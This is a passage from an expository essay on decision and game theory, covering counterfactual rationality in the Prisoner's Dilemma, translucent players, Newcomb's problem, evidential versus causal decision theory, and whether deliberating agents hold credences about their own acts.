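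If they stay the same, p equals q, and defecting earns her exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever she thinks Player 2 will do. So the dispute over whether cooperation can be rational in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is largely about this condition.

A defender of cooperation might insist that twins will choose alike, which leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes. Causal decision theorists reply that an outcome can be causally possible even if the player is sure it won't happen. If Player 2 is cooperating, and Player 1's choice has no effect on his, then she could get 3 by defecting. On their view, she has to take that outcome into account.

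### Shin, Zambrano and Board

The usual definition of rationality, which goes back to Aumann (1987), evaluates every action by what the player currently expects the others to do, and so implicitly assumes independence. Three later authors made the counterfactuals explicit.

In Shin's framework (1992), a player's state consists of certainty about his own action and a probability distribution over the others' actions. Shin defines distance so that the closest state in which the player acts differently has the same distribution over the others' actions. He adopts this independence condition as an axiom. A player is rational in Shin's sense exactly when he is rational in Aumann's sense.

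Zambrano (2004) asks what the player would believe if she acted differently. Zambrano compares both actions using the beliefs she has about the other player in the closest state where she takes another action. Bonanno uses the following game, relabelled here, to show how much this approach can differ from Aumann's definition.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
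| **Player 1: bottom** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 plays bottom and correctly believes that Player 2 plays right, so she expects 0. In the closest state in which she plays top, she believes that he plays left. Bottom would earn her 4 against left and top would earn her 2, so she is rational by Zambrano's definition. She is irrational by Aumann's definition because top would earn her 1 against right.

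Aumann's verdict seems better. When the player asks whether to switch, she needs to know what she now thinks would happen if she did, but Zambrano's definition uses what she would think after switching. It also doesn't justify cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it compares both actions using a single set of beliefs, and defecting is better whatever Player 2 does. The two definitions coincide if the player's beliefs about the other player are the same in the closest state as in the actual one.

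In *The Equivalence of Bayes and Causal Rationality in Games*, Board (2006) applies a selection function for the facts in every state a player considers possible. The player is causally rational if she does not believe that another action would earn her more. A four-state model from Bonanno shows that this definition allows cooperation.

| State | Player 1 does | Player 2 does | States Player 1 considers possible | Closest state in which she defects |
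|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | C | C | ω₂ only | ω₄ |
| ω₂ | C | C | ω₂ only | ω₃ |
| ω₃ | D | D | ω₃ only | ω₃ |
| ω₄ | D | C | ω₄ only | ω₄ |

At ω₁ she believes she is in ω₂, where defecting would lead to ω₃ and a payoff of 1. She therefore prefers to cooperate and get 2, and she is causally rational. In fact defecting would lead to ω₄ and earn her 3, so she chose well given a false belief, as Ann did with the mislabelled taps.

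According to Bonanno, Board's main result is that causal rationality coincides with Aumann's definition if and only if the causal form of independence holds. Board finds this condition plausible and points out that anyone who accepts it can use Aumann's simpler models instead. A modeller who thinks that players might influence one another, or might believe that they do, still needs the causal apparatus.

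### Players who are alike but do not influence each other

Identical twins in separate rooms might choose alike without either affecting the other. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green (1999) asked whether the laws of nature could guarantee matching choices while the choices remain causally independent. They added a relation called "nomic accessibility" to the epistemic model. It connects each state to every state consistent with the first state's laws. They suggested that such a case is possible by analogy with the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen phenomenon in quantum mechanics, in which measurements on two distant particles give correlated results although neither seems to cause the other.

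If there were such a law, a selection function consistent with it would have to pick a state in which both players defect whenever Player 1 supposes that she defects. She could then believe that Player 2 would defect if she did, without believing that her defection would cause his. However, Bonanno warns that this reading of the identicality assumption may be controversial, and no one has shown that human twins, or any other real players, are subject to such a law.

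Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* allows for correlated choices in game theory without appealing to a special law. Spohn wanted to avoid the conclusion that cooperation is irrational even when players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times, and he eventually decided to start with the single game. In a dependency equilibrium, each player assigns probabilities to the other's actions conditional on each of her own, and does what is best given those probabilities. Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is one such equilibrium.

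This seems to require each choice to cause the other, which Spohn recognises would be unintelligible. In later work that Bonanno quotes, Spohn explains that the players instead believe their actions have a common cause. Bonanno adds that game theorists already accept beliefs of this kind about other people. In an example of Aumann's, a third player knows that Players 1 and 2 went to the same business school but doesn't know what the school teaches. He may reasonably expect them to act alike, although neither influences the other.

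The comparison shows that correlation is compatible with causal independence, but not that a player may rely on the correlation when she chooses. Aumann's third player is only predicting, not considering what would happen if Player 1 acted differently. Stalnaker explains in a note on games with more than two players that independence means one player's choice could not have influenced another's, but does not determine whether a third party may treat one choice as evidence about the other.

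Suppose, for illustration, that a shared upbringing made both players trusting or both wary, with probability 0.5 each. A trusting player cooperates with probability 0.9, and a wary one defects with probability 0.9. If Player 1 is not yet sure what she will do, she can treat her own action as evidence about her upbringing, and therefore about Player 2.

| | Probability that Player 2 cooperates | Expected payoff |
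|---|---|---|
| **Conditionalising on "I cooperate"** | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| **Conditionalising on "I defect"** | 0.18 | 1.36 |
| **Intervening to cooperate** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Intervening to defect** | 0.5 | 2 |

If she conditionalises, p and q differ by 0.64, which is enough to favour cooperation. If she intervenes, the upbringing stays as it was, so p equals q and defection is better by 1. A common cause therefore justifies the belief "if I defect, he will defect", read as an indicative supposition, but not the belief "if I were to defect, he would defect". Bonanno treats his subjunctive restatement of the player's reasoning as essentially equivalent to her original "will" sentences, but the two are not equivalent for players linked by a common cause.

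### Translucent players

A player can also have an ordinary causal reason to think that the other's choice depends on hers. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass describe two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Each has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. If firm 1 believes that firm 2 would sue if it learned of firm 1's plan to sue, firm 1 may be better off not suing. Similarly, when two people play face to face, a player's guilt about planning to defect can show in her expression. Halpern and Pass call such players translucent, in contrast to the opaque players of standard game theory.

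Halpern and Pass's model has a closest-state function f(ω, i, x), which gives the state that would result if player i switched to strategy x at ω. As usual, this is ω itself if i already plays x there. Otherwise it can be any state in which i plays x, and the other players may act differently than they do at ω. The switch might set off a series of responses from the players, so Halpern and Pass interpret the selected state as the one in which the responses have settled down.

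Let c(ω′) be the probability that player i, at the state she is in, gives to ω′. Her counterfactual belief about switching to x is then

cₓ(ω′) = the sum of c(ω″) over every state ω″ with f(ω″, i, x) = ω′.

This is imaging on "player i plays x". Halpern and Pass call her rational in playing *a* if, for every alternative x,

Σ c(ω′) · u(a, s(ω′)) ≥ Σ c(ω′) · u(x, s(f(ω′, i, x))),

where u is her payoff and s(ω′) is what the other players do in ω′. The standard definition would have s(ω′) on both sides.

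These are her current beliefs about the result of switching, not the beliefs she would have afterwards. Halpern and Pass imagine a cautious player considering a reckless strategy. She estimates its results cautiously, although she might estimate them differently if she were in the frame of mind to adopt it.

Suppose that both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma intend to cooperate, and that Player 1 thinks that if she intended to defect, Player 2 would, with probability e, detect this and defect too. The closest-state function returns a single state, so the model represents Player 1's uncertainty by splitting α into two states.

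| State | What happens there | Probability | Closest state in which Player 1 defects | Her payoff in that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Both cooperate, and he would detect a switch | e | β (both defect) | 1 |
| α₂ | Both cooperate, and he would not detect a switch | 1 − e | γ (only she defects) | 3 |

Defecting yields e · 1 + (1 − e) · 3 = 3 − 2e, and cooperating yields 2, so cooperation is optimal when e is at least 1/2. At e = 0.3, she expects 2.4 from defecting and should defect. At e = 0.7, she expects 1.6 from defecting and should cooperate.

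The threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose that suing earns a firm 1, being sued costs it 100, and both firms get 0 if neither sues. A firm that expects the other to sue only if there is a leak then expects 1 − 100e from suing, so a leak probability just above 1% is enough to deter it. Our Prisoner's Dilemma is the same game with a penalty of 2 instead of 100 and 2 added to every payoff.

### What rational translucent players can do

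Game theorists usually also ask what happens if the players believe one another to be rational. With translucent players, a player must have a view about whether the others would still be rational if she switched strategies. Halpern and Pass say that a player counterfactually believes something if she is certain of it and now expects that it would still be true whichever strategy she switched to. They then define levels of rationality, with every player at level 0. A player is at level k + 1 if she is rational and counterfactually believes that all the other players are at level k. Common counterfactual belief of rationality holds when every player is at every level.

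The definition does not require a player to believe that she would still be rational after switching. She usually wouldn't be, since she has chosen the strategy she thinks best and may well consider the alternatives worse.

Halpern and Pass prove two main results about which strategies are compatible with common counterfactual belief of rationality. One is that these are exactly the rationalizable strategies if a player's switch leaves the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where the belief allows them only strategies that are also rationalizable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection is rationalizable.

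If the closest-state function can be anything, the compatible strategies are those that survive the repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies. A strategy σ is minimax dominated if some other strategy σ′ has a worst possible payoff that is higher than the best possible payoff from σ. No belief about how others would respond can justify playing such a strategy. But if σ is not minimax dominated, the player can justify it by believing that the others are doing whatever is best for her given σ, and that they would do whatever is worst for her if she switched.

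Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes this test. The worst payoff from defecting is 1 and the best from cooperating is 2, so defection does not minimax dominate cooperation. Defection passes too, since its best payoff is 3 and the worst from cooperating is 0. All four outcomes are therefore possible, including those where one player cooperates and the other defects, because the players may be wrong about each other. If each player also knows what the other is actually doing, a further theorem leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who cooperates and knows that the other defects gets 0, but she could be sure of at least 1 by defecting.

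The test excludes more in other games. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. When k = 3, announcing 1 earns at most 1 and any other announcement earns at least 1.5, so the test excludes 1. With 1 excluded, announcing 2 earns at most 2 and announcing 3 earns at least 2.5, so both players announce 3.

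The same game shows why the beliefs about rationality have to be counterfactual. Suppose both players announce 2, and each stays there because she thinks the other would drop to 1 if she went up to 3, leaving her with 1.5 instead of 2. Ordinary common belief of rationality does not exclude this outcome, because it concerns only what the players actually do. The outcome is excluded if each player also believes that the other would still be rational if she went up to 3, because announcing 1 is never rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat is to defect, which a rational player might well do.

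Fourny (2018) makes a stronger assumption, that the players perfectly predict one another's strategies and are rational in every possible world, and describes common counterfactual belief of rationality as a weaker form of it. Halpern and Pass also suggest a restriction in the opposite direction, limiting how far a player's beliefs about the others may shift when she supposes that she switches. Suppose the probability of any event may change by at most ε. If ε = 0, the players are opaque again. In general p − q cannot exceed ε, so cooperation in our Prisoner's Dilemma requires ε to be at least 1/2.

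### A demand of rationality or an assumption about the situation

If rationality required independence, it would sometimes require a false belief. Suppose that Player 2 is again the computer that copies Player 1's choice, but this time Player 1 has read its specification and so knows that it would defect if she did. To satisfy the independence condition, she would have to give up this belief, although it is true and she has excellent evidence for it.

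Harper and Stalnaker could answer that she is then not playing the game in the table, since the table represents players who choose independently. A modeller who wants to include the copying, or a leak, should use a larger game in which Player 2 can observe something and respond to it. This is easy for the copying computer but, as Halpern and Pass explain, harder for leaks. The larger game would have to specify how likely each leak is and how players respond to it, and since their responses might leak too, the sequence of leaks and responses would have no end. It is not even clear what it means to intend an action when players may revise their plans after every leak.

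The answer makes independence part of the description of the situation, however the modeller writes it down. Whether two firms or two people fit that description is a factual question, which they can answer wrongly even if they are reasonable.

The remaining case is a player who is certain that she cannot influence Player 2 but thinks they are alike. Bonanno concludes that her beliefs may be implausible or far-fetched but "are not necessarily irrational". That is right if she believes that her own defection would be evidence of his. If she believes that he would defect if she were to, she needs something like Bicchieri and Green's law to connect the two choices, because she has already ruled out any influence. Here independence does follow from rationality, but only given her beliefs about causes and the decision to suppose subjunctively. Whether she should cooperate then depends on which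 kind of supposition should guide a choice. The same question is in dispute in Newcomb's problem, where an agent faces a reliable predictor of its own decision.

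## Turning supposition into a choice

To state Newcomb's problem exactly, we need a rule that turns suppositions into a ranking of acts. The main decision theories share one. The agent supposes that it performs act A, works out how probable each outcome O is on that supposition, and averages the utilities of the outcomes using those probabilities:

value of A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O on supposing A) × u(O).

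It then performs an act with the highest value. The theories disagree about how to work out P(O on supposing A).

### States that the act does not affect

The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) managed without an explicit supposition. In his framework an act and a state of the world together fix an outcome, and the agent weighs the outcomes by its present probabilities for the states:

value of A = the sum, over all states S, of P(S) × u(the outcome of A in S).

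This goes wrong if the act affects the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. Suppose that passing adds 10 units of utility and studying subtracts 1. If he gives passing a probability of 0.5 whether or not he studies, studying has an expected utility of 4 and not studying has 5. But if his probability of passing would be 0.9 if he studied and 0.3 if he didn't, studying has an expected utility of 8 and not studying has only 3.

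The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. The student can meet this requirement by choosing different states: he would pass either way (0.3), he would pass only if he studied (0.6), or he would fail either way (0.1). Savage's formula then gives the correct values, 8 and 3. However, these states already contain suppositions, since each specifies what would happen under each act.

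### Conditionalising on the act

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), let the probabilities of the states depend on the act. He used conditional probabilities:

value of A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O | A) × u(O).

Evidential decision theory lets the student keep "pass" and "fail" as his states. It ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them, and it represents the agent as supposing the act indicatively.

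An act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. In a standard example, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so conditionalising on the act appears to count against it, even though quitting would not lower anyone's risk.

### Supposing the act subjunctively

Stalnaker suggested a remedy in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked it out. They replaced the conditional probability of an outcome with the probability of a counterfactual:

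value of A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(if A were performed, O would result) × u(O).

This is causal decision theory. The formula assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example where this assumption fails. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, so each has probability 0. The formula then values the bet at 0, the same as declining it.

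Lewis (1981) avoided this by using counterfactuals about chances. He averaged over dependency hypotheses, which are complete descriptions of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts:

value of A = the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) × u(A and K).

If the coin is fair, every hypothesis with positive probability gives heads a chance of one half, so the bet is worth −$99.50. The student's three states are also dependency hypotheses, so Lewis's theory looks much like Savage's with the right states specified.

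James Joyce (1999) used generalised imaging on the act instead. According to Gallow, all these versions agree when it is determinate which outcome each act would lead to, given some standard assumptions about outcomes and chances.

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The agent knows that a predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

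Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice, and the agent initially gives each of its two acts a probability of 0.5.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | probability 0.45, wins 1,000,000 | probability 0.05, wins 0 |
| **Takes two boxes** | probability 0.05, wins 1,001,000 | probability 0.45, wins 1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, conditionalising gives

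- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- two boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

Imaging with the contents of the box held fixed moves the probability of each state up or down its column, so the box is full with probability 0.5 under either supposition:

- one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- two boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000.

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both. The causal expected values depend on the agent's initial probabilities for its own acts. If it had thought itself 80% likely to take one box, the opaque box would be full with probability 0.74, and the values would be 740,000 for one box and 741,000 for both. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever the initial probabilities are.

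The conflict doesn't need a very good predictor. With these prizes, conditionalising favours one box as soon as the accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Savage's formula can give either answer, depending on how the modeller describes the states. If the states are "full" and "empty", it gives 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia also considers the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 whichever act the agent performs. The formula then gives 900,000 and 101,000. "Full" and "empty" are causally independent of the act but correlated with it. Whether the prediction is right is uncorrelated with the act but causally depends on it, because once the box is full, taking both boxes makes the prediction wrong. A modeller who requires the states to be independent of the act must therefore specify whether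 that means causally independent or uncorrelated.

Imaging has the same ambiguity. If the selection function holds fixed whether the predictor is right, rather than what is in the box, the probability of "takes two boxes, box empty" moves to "takes one box, box full", and the values are again 900,000 and 101,000. So imaging yields the causal answer only if the modeller defines closeness to fit the causal facts.

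### Dominance and winnings

The main argument for taking both boxes is dominance. The opaque box is either full or empty, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If it is full, taking both wins 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both wins 1,000 instead of nothing. A friend who could see inside the box would advise taking both either way.

An evidentialist can answer that the student who refused to study also argued from dominance, and that such arguments fail when the acts and states are not independent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that supposes it takes both boxes should be 90% confident that the opaque box is empty. The causal decision theorist replies that the student went wrong because studying would have helped him pass, whereas taking only the opaque box does not help to fill it.

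Some theorists think one-boxing is clearly rational if the predictor never errs, because the agent is then certain to win 1,000,000 by taking one box and 1,000 by taking both. Howard Sobel's reply matches the one about identical twins: an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have won 1,000 more by taking both.

Those who favour one box point instead to the winnings. At 90% accuracy, people who take one box win 900,000 on average, and people who take two win 101,000. They ask why two-boxing leaves people poorer if it is rational. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally. Nine out of ten one-boxers faced a full box, compared with one in ten two-boxers. Among people who faced a full box, two-boxers won more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people who faced an empty one.

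Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. In his notation, the average winnings of people who take one box are E(U | A = one box), which evidential decision theory tells an agent to maximise. Causal decision theory tells an agent to maximise E(U(one box)), which is what people would win on average if someone made them all take one box after the predictor had filled the boxes. The argument about winnings is unlikely to change anyone's mind, because each theory does best when performance is defined as the average it maximises.

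Sjölander proposes to score theories by intervening earlier, such as by teaching everyone in a population to follow a given theory. This could change what a predictor finds when it examines them. Causal decision theorists can accept that such training is beneficial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Functional decision theorists reject this separation of the act from the disposition.

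### Whether the two theories really conflict

Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory also recommends taking two boxes. The predictor presumably bases its prediction on the agent's beliefs and desires, which also produce the agent's choice. If the agent already knows what it believes and wants, its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so the probability of a full box is the same whichever act it chooses. By the same argument, the theory lets a smoker who has noticed her craving go on smoking. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after inner signs like the craving.

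The defence depends on self-knowledge that an agent may lack. Paul Horwich objected that an agent can know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice. Simon Huttegger later developed the defence by modelling the agent's deliberation, but he notes that the theories can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rules out the tickle defence by defining the problem so that nothing the participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, may change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. He argues that a real predictor could meet this condition by using ordinary statistical patterns, and be accurate enough for the theories to disagree. He thinks common sense favours taking both boxes in such a concrete case. Horwich, in *Decision Theory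 in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, had argued that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the matter. Neal's cases are more familiar than Nozick's, but a committed evidentialist could accept every detail and still take one box.

Neal gives a different answer for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the participant cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and cares about the real participant's winnings. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put 1,000,000 in it, and if she is real, taking one box costs her 1,000. One-boxing therefore causes an expected gain of 499,500, so an agent that takes one box does not necessarily follow evidential decision theory.

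### What preferences reveal about beliefs

A representation theorem lists conditions on an agent's preferences and proves that an agent who satisfies them ranks its options as if it were maximising expected utility. Jeffrey's theorem, which draws on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, concerns preferences among propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and the agent must be able to divide any proposition it considers possible into more specific ones. There are two more distinctive conditions:

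- **Averaging:** if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" ranks between them, or level with both if they are equally good.
- **Impartiality:** take two equally good, incompatible propositions, and join each by "or" to a third proposition that is incompatible with both and better or worse than they are. If the results are equally good, the two propositions count as equally probable, and the result must be the same whichever such third proposition one uses.

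These conditions do not generally determine the agent's probabilities. Suppose that a farmer gives rain a probability of 0.5, and values rain at 1 and no rain at −1. A second farmer gives rain a probability of 0.75, and values rain at 2/3 and no rain at −2. We can get the second farmer's probabilities P′ and values V′ from the first's by setting

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + V(X)/2) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + V(X)/2).

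V′ rises whenever V does, so the two farmers rank all propositions alike, and no choice between propositions could reveal which farmer is more confident of rain. Jeffrey's theorem fixes the probabilities only if values have no upper or lower limit. Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but it requires preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states, and each outcome must be equally good in every state.

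Joyce's theorem supplements the agent's preference ranking with a ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in them. Both rankings include comparisons across suppositions, such as whether the agent is more confident that the box is full on supposing that it takes one box than on supposing that it takes two. Under each supposition, the rankings must satisfy conditions like Jeffrey's. They must also fit together, so that if the agent's preferences imply that two propositions are equally probable, the agent is equally confident in them. The probabilities under each supposition are then unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

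The theorem leaves open how the agent supposes. It gives Jeffrey's theory if the agent's probabilities under suppositions come from conditionalising, and causal decision theory if they come from imaging guided by causes. Joyce prefers the second, subjunctive kind of supposition because he regards decision-making as "an essentially subjunctive endeavor".

A theorem that starts from preferences alone also cannot show that the probabilities it produces are the agent's real degrees of belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person confused about bets on a coin may bet as if heads had a probability of 60%, although the evidence has led him to believe it is 40%. Joyce's theorem is less exposed to this problem because it starts from comparisons of confidence as well as preferences.

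### Indicative conditionals in deliberation

DeRose argued in 2010 that people deliberate with indicative conditionals. One piece of evidence is that "if I put Eve in this situation, she will sin, but if I were to put her in it, she wouldn't" sounds inconsistent. The two sentences about Oswald don't sound inconsistent together, so the indicative and the subjunctive seem to be closer in meaning when they concern future acts.

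Not every well-founded indicative conditional is a good guide to action, however. In a case DeRose adapts from Gibbard, Pete is playing poker and has secretly learned his opponent's cards. Sigmund knows this, but not what the cards are. He can reasonably say "if Pete calls, he will win", because Pete would call only with the better hand. Snoopy has seen that Pete's hand is worse and says "if Pete calls, he will not win", and Pete should base his decision only on what Snoopy says.

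DeRose's explanation is that Sigmund's conditional rests on backtracking, reasoning from an act back to its causes and then forward to their other effects. He excludes such conditionals from deliberation, which also rules out "if I take one box, I will get the million", because it relies on reasoning back from the choice to what the predictor saw. An indicative supposition that is not allowed to revise beliefs about the act's causes works much like an intervention, so DeRose's view fits causal decision theory better than its emphasis on indicatives might suggest.

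*Discussion: DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* disputes the explanation. Sigmund need not reason backwards, since he can start from Pete's policy of calling only with the better hand. But his conditional holds only while Pete follows that policy. If Pete called because he had heard the conditional, he would no longer be following the policy, and there would be no reason to believe the conditional. On this account, a conditional is useless in deliberation if it is acceptable only when the agent does not use it to deliberate. The account also explains why a spectator placing a side bet can rely on Sigmund's remark.

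Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, agrees with DeRose about indicatives and gives them a simple meaning. "If I take action *a*, the outcome will be *x*" is true unless the agent takes *a* and the outcome is not *x*. Every such sentence about *a* is trivially true for an agent certain that it will not take *a*, so Bonanno requires the agent to consider each of its actions possible. The agent can then evaluate an action by looking only at the states in which it takes that action.

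This is the counterpart of conditionalising for all-or-nothing belief. If the agent believes that the predictor never errs, it considers only two states possible, "one box, full" and "two boxes, empty". Bonanno's rule then favours taking one box, unless some further restriction is added.

### Telling which theory a model embodies

The most direct way to classify an agent is to find the quantity it maximises. Sjölander writes each agent as an equation for its act. An evidential agent chooses the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), and a causal agent chooses the *a* with the highest E(U(*a*)). Both expectations are calculated from the agent's own model of the world. Several of the models discussed so far can be classified this way.

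| Model | How the agent evaluates an act | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann's definition of rationality | By its present beliefs about the other players | Causal, if the players are causally independent |
| Halpern and Pass's translucent players | By imaging, where others may respond to the act | Causal |
| Spohn's dependency equilibria | By probabilities conditional on the act | Evidential |
| Bonanno's material conditionals | By the states in which it performs the act | Evidential, unless the modeller adds a restriction |

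If the formula uses a selection function, the modeller also has to check what the function holds fixed, because imaging can reproduce the evidential answer exactly. A causal model with an arrow from the act to the prediction can do so too.

When only an agent's behaviour is visible, one can test whether it reasons causally or evidentially by varying the correlation between its choice and the prediction while keeping the causal facts fixed. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one could raise the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 90% without changing the prizes or letting the predictor simulate the agent. A causal agent takes both boxes throughout, while an evidential agent switches to one box just above 50%. An agent that never switches might still be evidential if it knows its own motives well enough for the tickle defence to apply.

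If an act has probability 0, Jeffrey's formula leaves its value undefined, unless the modeller treats conditional probabilities as basic. Gibbard and Harper's formula still gives the act a value, and it does not require the agent to have probabilities for its own acts at all.

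## Deciding whether the agent has beliefs about its present choice

In the worked example of Newcomb's problem, the agent gave each of its own acts a probability of 0.5 before choosing. The probability an agent gives to taking an action it is now deciding about is called an own-act credence. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a model of a deciding agent should contain no own-act credences. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

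Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim. The weak thesis is that an agent making a choice gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all.

The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for anything the act is evidence about. If an event E is more or less probable given act A than otherwise, then

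P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the agent gives the opaque box a 0.74 probability of being full. Its credence that it will take one box must then be (0.74 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.8. Gibbard and Harper's formula doesn't mention the agent's credences about its own acts, but in Newcomb's problem it uses the probability that the box is full, which determines those credences. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts this consequence and denies that Newcomb's problem, so described, is a proper decision problem.

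### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn and Levi both start from the idea that an agent's bets reveal its probabilities. If a bet pays 200 if E happens, and an agent is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90, the agent's betting rate for E is 90/200, or 0.45.

Suppose an agent values act B at 4 more than act A, and someone offers it a bet on its doing A. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, the agent can gain 5, which is more than the 4 it loses by not doing B, so it should take the bet and do A. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the agent can gain only 2, so it should decline and do B. The odds are the same in both cases, since the price is two thirds of the payout. Spohn concludes that willingness to bet on one's own act depends on the net gain, not the odds, so the agent has no betting rate for A and hence no probability for it.

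Rabinowicz points out that this argument assumes the agent is certain it will do A once it has bet on A. If that certainty comes from knowing that it is rational, then when nobody offers a bet, the agent also knows that it won't do A, which contradicts the weak thesis. He repairs the argument by assuming only that the offer makes A more probable, which is enough to prevent the bet from measuring how probable A was before.

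The repaired argument may also rule out credences about next year's acts, since a bet on those acts also gives the agent a motive for acting. Forgetting the bet right after making it would remove the motive, but an agent that chooses the bet and the act together has no time to forget.

Rabinowicz accepts that an agent's credences about its own acts are not betting rates, and takes this as a reason not to equate credences with betting rates in general. He describes an arrangement that would reveal these credences. The agent commits to a bet on A with price C and payout S, with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell the bet. Buying is worth P(A) × S − C and selling is worth C − P(A) × S. An agent that judges the commitment by the worse of these values accepts only if both are zero, which means C/S = P(A). He admits that such complete ignorance is rare.

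### Levi's argument from empty principles

Levi uses the bets differently. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, and someone offers it a bet that pays S if it does *a*. The agent controls both whether it bets and what it does, so at any price below S it does best to take the bet and do *a*. Its betting rate for *a* is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will do *a*. But Levi thinks that an act is an option only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so *b* would not be an option.

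The same reasoning applies to every decision, so the only acts available would be the best ones, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi gives up the agent's credences about its own acts to avoid this result. He doesn't claim that having them is incoherent.

Rabinowicz objects that someone willing to do two things together may not be willing to do either alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he won't want to accelerate. Likewise, an agent that doubts it will do *a* shouldn't pay the full S for the bet. Levi answers that a deliberating agent shouldn't have this doubt, because it can choose the whole combination. An agent that considers the bet by itself is no longer deciding about *a*.

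I think Levi is right about the combination, but it also means that the price reflects the agent's control over *a* rather than its expectation of doing *a*. He can accept that, since he holds that a probability is useful in deliberation only if it helps determine expected values. He calls an own-act credence that doesn't a "useless epiphenomenon". His argument therefore depends on whether such credences have any other use.

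### What own-act credences might be for

Spohn thinks an agent's credences about its own present acts play no role in its decision, because it chooses the act it likes most, however probable that act is. Rabinowicz replies that an agent may have had good evidence yesterday about what it would do today, and beginning to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence. Own-act credences can also save effort, since an agent need not think hard about an unattractive option that it is unlikely to take. Spohn responds, in a private comment that Rabinowicz prints, that this treats decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation, which he says it isn't.

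James Joyce agrees with Spohn that an agent's credences about its own present acts play no part in justifying an act, but he thinks we need them to explain how deliberation produces the act. On his view, an agent's belief about what it is deciding to do tends to make itself true, so the belief is part of how the agent controls its act.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the arguments for the thesis and warns that if agents had to lack credences whenever they deliberated, credence gaps would be widespread and would cause trouble for the ratio formula for conditional probability and for conditionalisation. Rabinowicz is less worried, because evidential decision theory needs only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, which a modeller can treat as basic.

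Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether an agent has credences about its present choice is terminological or relative to a model. This seems right for the modeller's purposes. The modeller can often leave these credences out when modelling the moment of choice, but needs them to model an agent that changes its mind as it notices its own inclinations.

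### Present and later choices

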